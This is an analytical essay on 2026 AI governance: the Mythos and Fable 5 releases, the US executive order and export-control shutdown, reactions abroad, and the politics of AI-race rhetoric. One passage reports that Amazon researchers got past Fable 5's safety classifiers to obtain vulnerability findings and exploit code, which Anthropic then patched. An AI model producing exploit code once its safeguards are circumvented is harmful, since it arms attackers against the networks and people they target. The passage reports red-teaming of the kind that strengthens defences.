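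Finance officials reacted first. On 10 April Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes the reaction elsewhere. The governor of the Bank of England warned that Anthropic might now be able to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". Officials at the European Central Bank quietly asked banks how well they were protected, and Canada's finance minister likened the threat to the closing of the Strait of Hormuz.

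All 11 named partners were American. Britain was the only other country whose government got access, through its institute. Two days after publishing the test results, it drew on what it had learned to advise business leaders in an open letter. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times, but they could not agree on how to share the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency got only a meeting in San Francisco. Even CISA, the US agency that protects civilian networks, still had no access later that month.

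Britain's advantage came from the safety body it had set up in 2023, which had the staff to test a frontier model and an established relationship with the company. The EU had more legal power over AI developers than Britain, but that did not get it access to the model in April.

### From opposition to an executive order

Until then the Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, and in December 2025 he signed an order to discourage states from writing their own AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). On 20 March 2026, 18 days before Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House proposed a legislative framework that would largely leave American companies alone so that they could outpace Chinese ones.

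The administration was also in a feud with Anthropic. The company had tried to stop the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". But on 17 April the White House hosted Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and afterwards took a much friendlier tone, possibly because officials wanted to use the model.

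The administration invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, but he rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump signed a revised version privately on 2 June. BGR calls this version scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls it nearly identical to the earlier draft. The main change was apparently a shorter period of early government access, reduced from 90 days to 30.

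The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the arrangement in section 3:

- Officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
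- Developers and officials may choose those partners together.

Other sections required agencies to strengthen their own defences and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate software repairs. The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The link between Mythos and this order is about as strong as any in the history of AI demonstrations. The order does not name the model, but it deals almost entirely with the ability Mythos had shown, and the White House had published a very different policy less than three weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with officials on the approach for the ten weeks to 30 June, which puts the start at about 21 April.

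Some of the order's content was older. Government testers had been working with Anthropic for nearly two years, and the March framework had already called for agencies to have the "technical capacity" to understand frontier models. GZERO Media points out that voters were turning against AI over jobs and data centres. That might have pushed the administration towards some kind of regulation, but it doesn't explain why the order was about cyberattacks.

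### The June shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same model with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked requests that looked like preparation for an attack.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to switch both models off for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it could not block only foreign nationals.

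The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and a partner in testing Mythos. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive took his concerns to the White House.

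Anthropic replied that the evidence was trivial. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the report gives no evidence that foreigners lost access to a dangerous capability they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had lost its trust.

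Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations that were circulating. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without asking the White House. The other was that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic, which Transformer also suspects in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

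A ban on foreigners is an odd response to a weak safeguard, because an American criminal could use the same trick. It would make more sense as a response to the South Korean deal. But the government may have chosen the ban only because it had the power to impose it. Congress had passed no law that let the government recall a dangerous model, and export controls could take effect the same day. The Amazon report is the best explanation for the timing, since both the company and the administration referred to the vulnerabilities, though the feud probably made officials less willing to wait.

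On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important models, warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for research. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models" (quoted in Rinehart, 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*).

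### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to the public on 26 June. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked the company to start with a small group instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder.

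OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it objected to such government vetting becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

Critics from across the political spectrum concluded that the United States now licensed AI models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from FAI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argued that the June order had in practice set up an involuntary approval system. Rinehart, who writes for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called it an "ad hoc licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that what happened to Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. It accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but called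 for Congress to write the rules and the courts to review each decision.

The best counterargument is the text of the order, which expressly declines to require developers to ask permission. No law requires this either. The two cases also differed, because Anthropic was under a legal directive and OpenAI had agreed to a request. Another essay, Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order changed little and continued the administration's usual practice of governing by executive discretion.

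The critics are right about the effect, because a company that releases a powerful model against the government's wishes now knows that Commerce can withdraw it within hours. But unlike applicants under an ordinary licensing system, companies aren't told what they must prove. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its framework, but it did not publish the document, the tests or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release the framework.

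The system has not stopped American companies from releasing models. By October Anthropic was offering several newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned in June that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A delay of two or three weeks probably did little of either, but longer delays might do more.

### Two shocks abroad

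In April 2026, other governments learned how much damage a frontier model could do and how useful it was for defence. In June they learned that Washington could cut them off from one without warning. Both were reasons to want sovereign AI, the first because it showed the value of having access to a frontier model and the second because it showed the risk of relying on the United States for that access.

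Suppose a country relies on foreign AI. Its expected loss from a cut-off is p × D, where p is the chance that the supplier withdraws access in a given year and D is the damage if that happens. If, to use invented numbers, p is 2 percent and D is 100, the expected loss is 2. Mythos makes frontier AI more important to national defence, so D rises to 300 and the expected loss to 6. The shutdown then raises p to 10 percent and the expected loss to 30. Without Mythos, the expected loss after the shutdown would have been only 10. In this example, the shutdown raises the expected loss by more than Mythos does, partly because Mythos came first.

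What politicians said fits this pattern. In April they talked mainly about protecting banks and networks, and in June about independence. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected the reactions four days after the directive:

- In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised his country for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive AI.
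- In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for president in 2027, called the shutdown a "wake-up call".
- In the European Parliament, the German member Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

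These politicians cited the shutdown, not the model's abilities. But few of the people Nolan quotes had a budget. One who did, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan, treated the episode as a question of military strength, saying that "the central question" for national security was now AI capability.

The largest European programme came too early to be a response to the shutdown. On 3 June, nine days before the directive, the European Commission published a Technological Sovereignty Package aimed at €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. Mythos could have influenced it, but the Commission would have had only eight weeks to draft two major laws. The Commission justified the package by citing a general dependence on foreign technology, and Nolan traces European distrust to Trump's tariffs and his demand for Greenland.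 Delegates at a summit in New Delhi had discussed a coalition of "middle powers" in AI in February, before Mythos or the shutdown.

The package may also achieve less than announced. The Commission had not said where the €422 billion would come from, and only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, who heads a campaign for European technology, called it "very feeble". The Parliament and the member governments still had to approve the two laws, which usually takes more than a year.

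Canada and Japan also wanted their own AI before 2026. Canada's finance minister reacted to the model as a threat to the financial system, but the country's main funding for sovereign computing dated from two years earlier. By the end of 2025, Japan's government was reportedly planning a large programme for domestic models.

| Commitment | Date | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: C$2 billion for AI computing | April 2024 | before both shocks |
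| Japan: about 1 trillion yen over five years for domestic AI, as reported | December 2025 | before both |
| EU: sovereignty package | 3 June 2026 | after Mythos, before the shutdown |
| EU: call for bids to build AI gigafactories | 30 July 2026 | after both, but announced in February 2025 |
| Britain: £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | 2026 Budget | after both |

Only the British funding was new after June, and it pays for protection against AI rather than a British alternative to Claude. The shutdown gave supporters of sovereign AI their best example yet of why dependence is risky, but by December it had led to far more speeches than funding or legislation. This could change, since six months is a short time for public budgets.

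Governments may have a cheaper response. Froman expects countries to choose between American models that they could lose at any moment and free, mostly Chinese models that are slightly less advanced. A government that keeps a copy of a free model cannot lose it to an export order. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that Europe should build alliances and smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost of an all-out race.

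### China's response

China had the best reason to treat Mythos as a Sputnik moment. A rival had made a public advance with military uses, and Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies used software in which the model had found flaws. In the New York Times report, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called Mythos China's "second wake-up call after ChatGPT". Jeffrey Ding, who wrote a standard account of the 2017 plan, told the newspaper that some Chinese researchers privately worried about falling further behind.

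Two weeks after the announcement, the Chinese government had made no major public statement. A spokesperson for its Washington embassy said only that China wasn't familiar with the details and supported a peaceful and open cyberspace. Officials may still have been worried, since a government that thinks its networks are exposed has little reason to say so.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, says the ministry wanted to prevent misuse and promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models on computers abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the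 listed technologies in advance.

The ministry is not known to have linked the proposal to Mythos or to the American shutdown. The timing allows for a connection, and Chinese officials may have learned from the shutdown that a government could treat an AI model as a controlled export. But China already had this kind of rule. It restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020, when the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok. In January 2026, three months before Mythos, the same ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

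The proposal also resembles the American directive only loosely. Washington cut off foreigners who were using a model over the internet, while the Chinese draft does not restrict access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. China would therefore keep valuable technology at home while its companies continued to offer their models to foreigners, including some who had recently learned that they could not rely on American ones.

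### The British proposal for human control

Britain responded by proposing cooperation. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: people would be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in; developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts would check developers' work; and AI would serve the public and be kept out of criminals' hands.

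Burnham said AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". He also cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had made possible, but he didn't mention Mythos or the shutdown as his reason. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and Britain's AI Security Institute had briefed him by letter.

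The plan for an agreement was older than these warnings. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported it on 22 September, with Britain as an "honest broker". The November warnings therefore explain the urgency and the emphasis on human control better than they explain the decision to seek a deal. Mythos may have helped indirectly, because it made the institute's advice more valuable to ministers and made AI-enabled attacks an ordinary government concern. As with the Bletchley summit in 2023, British officials already had a proposal and an expert body when the danger began to seem closer.

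Britain has not yet reached any agreement. It plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to join.

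Britain also needs American cooperation to test the most capable models. Its institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but the American directive barred all foreign nationals, with no exception for testers from allied countries. Independent checks on these models, one of Burnham's four guardrails, will depend on whether Washington's unpublished framework gives foreign experts access to them.

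## Who calls an AI result a Sputnik moment, and why

In 1957 Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev each had his own reasons for telling Americans that Sputnik meant they were losing. When Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025, his investment firm had recently campaigned against an AI safety bill in California. People who use the label usually want something from a government, and many wanted it before the result appeared. They may still be right about the result, but their use of the label is weak evidence of who is ahead.

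### A history of race talk

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces the story of an American AI race with China from 2017 to 2025. The story is broader than the Sputnik label, because people can talk about a race without pointing to a new result. In a companion article in Transformer, one of the researchers wrote that technology companies used the story to promote policies ranging from export controls and military contracts to lighter regulation.

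The companion article quotes congressional testimony, advertisements, essays and submissions to the government, and sets them beside the speakers' investments, contracts and former jobs. This is a good way to show who stood to gain, but it can't show what the speakers believed. The article also doesn't systematically compare the speakers with people who gave the same warnings and had nothing to sell.

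Companies first used the story to resist regulation and to sell to the Pentagon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes for a congressional hearing. The notes, quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook.

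The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI wanted a bigger military budget for AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. CSET had estimated that the two governments spent similar amounts on AI research in 2018, though Wang may have been counting something else. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

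The Biden and Trump administrations both said they were in a race with China, but they disagreed about how to win it. Biden's officials increasingly worried that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to slow China down by limiting its access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, thought winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which requires selling American products abroad.

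Transformer also disputes that the Chinese government is racing towards AGI. It points out that AGI is nearly absent from China's main policy documents and that the government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

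That is plausible for superintelligence but would be wrong about ordinary technological rivalry. China did not need American lobbyists to suggest competing in AI. In 2016 Deng Zhidong was urging his government to overtake other countries in the field, and a year later the State Council set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation.

### Warnings and requests

The earliest example in Transformer's account is from 2017, when, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", though this is one person's judgement of a private conversation. Altman was warning of a secret project rather than a public result, so outsiders could not check his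 claim.

By March 2025 OpenAI had a real Chinese success to cite. In its submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. China may be a good reason for some of these requests, but it is probably not the main reason for all of them, since OpenAI would benefit from each one even if China had no AI industry.

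California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, a group funded by Meta made a similar argument against state AI laws in general.

Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's AI order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 appeared, and its main requirements would not have applied to a model like R1. An American company could have used thirty times as much computing power as DeepSeek used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, without reaching the order's threshold. China also had rules for public chatbots, though they were mostly about political content.

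The table shows what various groups asked for in the name of competing with China and what they could expect to gain. Most of the requests come from Transformer's account.

| Who | Request | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor | rejection of SB 1047 | lighter rules for the AI companies it backs |
| OpenAI, a developer | data centres, government use of AI, looser copyright rules | lower costs and more customers |
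| Anthropic, a developer | tighter chip controls | weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia, a chip designer | looser chip controls | sales in China |
| Palantir and Scale AI, defence contractors | a larger Pentagon budget for AI | contracts |
| White House science office | support for the Genesis Mission and research reforms | money and authority for its programme |

Legislators gain an argument that appeals to both parties. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

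Some senators may have picked up the argument from company witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives were the first to connect lightly regulated AI with the defence of American values, and that several senators then repeated the connection. Those senators may already have had the idea before the hearings.

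Research institutes depend on governments and donors taking their subject seriously, and some of their leaders have business interests too. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that warned in 2021 of losing to China, then founded a think tank to continue its work. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, notes that in 2023 he started White Stork, a company developing AI attack drones for Ukraine. His warnings about China began in 2017, so the company can't explain them, but he now has a commercial reason to want more military AI.

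Companies have plenty of lobbyists to make their case. The consumer group Public Citizen found in *Generative Influence* that AI lobbying had grown by 265 percent in three years. The 30 organisations that hired the most AI lobbyists in 2025 were all companies or business groups. These figures cover every AI issue, including many unrelated to China.

### Two ways to win

Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want the United States to win, but they ask for opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and asked for tighter chip controls. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

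They disagree because they define winning differently. If the winner is whoever first builds some very powerful system, each chip sold to China helps China. But if the winner is whoever supplies most of the world's AI, Huawei gets a chance to make a sale whenever Nvidia doesn't.

Other advocates disagree about export controls. Testimony published in 2026 by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race". It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. The Fulcrum's *Overbroad AI Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* also assumes that the winner will gain decisive advantages, but argues for looser controls. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026),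 the consensus on chips had broken down by April 2026 into a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry.

A call to win the race is therefore not enough for officials to choose a policy. They have to decide what they would be winning and whether a given measure would help, and they can't answer either question by pointing to a Chinese model.

### Interest is not refutation

A speaker's interest doesn't make a warning false, but it is a reason to look for other evidence. Nvidia would probably say that chip controls backfire whether or not they do, so its opinion is weak evidence either way. The same is true of Amodei's opinion that they work. Some of the other evidence supports the people who gave the warnings.

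Chinese models have come within months of the best American ones. Schmidt was wrong in 2017 to say that China would be ahead by 2025, but his forecast looks better now than it did before R1. CNAS (2026) reports that Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash now use Chinese models. These companies have no obvious political reason to exaggerate China's abilities and would be unlikely to use models that didn't work. Even Graylin, who criticizes race talk and disputes much of Washington's strategy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine".

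Profit and sincere belief are also hard to separate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a financial reason to keep saying that AI matters enormously, but someone who believed his essay would also invest in those industries.

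Some people who urge competition also urge safety rules, which counts against the view that race talk is only an excuse for deregulation. Amodei has warned about the dangers of AI for years, and Schmidt's commission wanted regular talks with China. Altman is a less clear example, since he told the Senate in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, argues that Anthropic's support for both competition and safety rules is incoherent, because limits on AI development would require cooperation from China, which Anthropic wants to deprive of chips.

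The two positions are in tension but can be reconciled. During the Cold War the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union and still signed arms control treaties with it. A large lead might also give American developers time to be careful, but only if they would use it to slow down. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, says the company will delay development if it believes it has a significant lead and has not contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic itself would judge whether both conditions hold.

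The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, also makes a serious argument against cooperation. It argues that the United States would obey an AI treaty because its courts would enforce it, while China's leaders would ignore it. It adds that China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. American companies have an interest in announcing an AI race and, if the institute is right, Chinese officials have an interest in denying that there is one.

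Governments can also reject the argument. In 2021 an industry group warned that bills to limit the power of big technology companies would endanger national security, and twelve former security officials made much the same argument in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that technology companies funded or worked with. The Biden administration had already rejected the argument that July, when it stated in an executive order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was to promote competition at home, not to tolerate domestic monopolies. The AI Now Institute points out that China was itself acting against the market power of Alibaba and Tencent at the time.

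Self-interest therefore explains what people ask for better than it explains their alarm. There is good evidence that Chinese developers are close behind. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI, and hardly any that a particular American rule, such as SB 1047, would have decided the outcome. Lobbyists tend to present these three claims as one, so that the evidence for the first seems to support the others.

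### Where the critics stand

The people who study talk of an AI race have positions of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race a "dangerous fiction" before the April study, and Hashim edits Transformer, which covers AI policy and safety. People who want strong safety rules have a reason to discredit the idea of a race, because companies often use it to argue against such rules.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the journalist who wrote the companion article works. But it has also supported the other side of the argument by funding CSET and RAND, two research institutes that the article says helped persuade Biden's officials to contain China. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive now works at Anthropic. The funding doesn't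 seem to have protected these organisations from criticism, since the article criticises several of them.

### The label in 2026

The phrase appeared again on 2 July 2026 in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), which described today's Sputnik as an AI model "trained in China by an adversary". Two weeks later the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that topped coding leaderboards within a day. The research firm GlobalData found several prominent people on social media calling Kimi K3 an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers*.

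Some of those who made the comparison were judging quickly. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early tests might overstate how well the model did real work, and Moonshot didn't plan to let developers download it until 27 July.

*Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prominent Americans drew different lessons from Kimi K3 within a day. Sacks blamed regulation, while the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion when Chinese companies spent so much less.

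Officials also considered restricting Chinese models in the United States. By then American companies disagreed among themselves. Axios quotes a commentator who took the leading laboratories' lobbying against open models, which anyone can download, as proof that the laboratories felt threatened. But much of Silicon Valley depends on such models, and *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that it "revolted" at the idea of a crackdown. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, used the race with China to argue against the restrictions, saying that Congress might stop the United States from catching up.

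Opponents of the June order that shut down Anthropic's models had done the same. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu released a free model days after the shutdown and that its shares rose as much as 48 percent.

Members of Congress used the AI race with China to argue both for and against government action. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 11 June, members of both parties warned that the United States could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards around AI. A month later Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, wrote that the race depended on "smart policy, not government control" (Babin, 2026, *Trump sees the China threat*).

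Babin did not oppose government spending. The following week his committee heard Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and a former Scale AI executive, defend the Genesis Mission. Kratsios said more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research. Some of that research may be older work under a new name. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that Republicans called the mission essential for staying ahead of China, but that the committee split along party lines over science funding.

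Others have used the race to attack opponents. In the spring, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. The head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, accused American lawmakers who wanted more regulation of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Yet Transformer notes that the Trump administration was itself considering official talks with China about AI that same month.

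Some people who accept the language of a race reject its usual goal. On 4 December the Democratic senator Mark Kelly wrote in Time that if there is a race, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans" (Kelly, 2026, *The AI Race America Needs to Win*).

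## Does the framing speed up state-backed racing?

American officials and companies have described AI as a race with China since at least 2017. Governments have since announced large AI programmes and dropped some safety rules, but they usually had other reasons too, so it is hard to tell how much the race framing contributed.

### What would count as racing

One sign of state-backed racing would be new public money for AI development. Another would be a deadline set with a rival in mind, such as President Kennedy's 1961 promise to reach the moon by the end of the decade. A third would be a government relaxing safety rules because it fears they will slow its developers down.

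An action counts as racing only if the government would have done less without a rival, so none of these signs is proof. A government may pay for AI because it wants better hospitals, or repeal a rule because it dislikes regulation in general.

Export controls should be considered separately from state-backed racing because a ban on chip sales slows the rival without speeding up the government's own developers. A government can also combine such a ban with strict rules at home, as President Biden's administration did when it restricted chip exports and required American developers to report their safety tests. The distinction is less clear once the rival responds, since American controls gave China a stronger reason to speed up its own chip industry.

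### How talk of a race could start one

The best-known warning came soon after China published its 2017 plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that an actual race, or just the story that one was under way, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goals, but wanted researchers to look for descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation.

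Chatham House (2023) warned that officials who feel they are in a race may skip ethical rules when an advantage seems urgent, or follow those rules only as long as the rules help the country get ahead.

In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, a second state feels less safe and does the same, and both end up worse off. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) applies this idea to AI, arguing that an us-versus-them story wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to race.

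Some invented numbers show how a false belief about a race can become true. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes like this, and its rival has the same preferences:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Government races | 8 | 4 |

Let s be the probability the government assigns to the rival racing. Holding back is worth 10 × (1 − s), and racing is worth 8 × (1 − s) + 4 × s, so racing is better when s is above one third. If officials think s is 0.2, holding back is worth 8 and racing 7.2, so they hold back. After a year of speeches about the rival's ambitions, they think s is 0.4. Holding back is now worth 6 and racing 6.4, so they race. The rival sees this and races too, which the officials can cite as evidence that they were right about it. Both governments end up with 4, when each could have had 10 if both had held back.

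The result depends heavily on the value of being the only country to race. If it were 12 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice whatever officials believed about the rival, and talk would not change the decision. Many disagreements about race framing are about this number. People who think the first country to build AGI will dominate the world will put it very high, while those who think such a system could escape its makers' control will put it low, because the winner would suffer too. Race talk can therefore encourage racing both by making the rival seem more likely to race and by making victory seem more valuable.

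Governments may be especially prone to misjudging their rivals' progress in AI. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that planes and missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities. Satellite photographs probably helped to end fears of a missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre can't show how capable the unreleased model inside is.

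Sputnik itself offers some support for the idea of a self-fulfilling race. Eisenhower did not think he was racing, but his satellite announcement gave Korolev a rival to beat.

### Proposals for a crash programme

The clearest American call for state-backed racing came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its 2024 report, the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI and acquiring it. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

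The recommendation came in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1. The commissioners had adopted the language of a race without a Sputnik moment to prompt it.

The Genesis Mission is the closest the government has come to such a programme. It used the same comparison but came with no new appropriation. Race framing may have helped produce both, but it did not produce spending close to what the comparison implies, at least in public budgets.

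### Race framing as an argument against rules

Race framing has had more visible success against regulation. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many policymakers have accepted what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any oversight could. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

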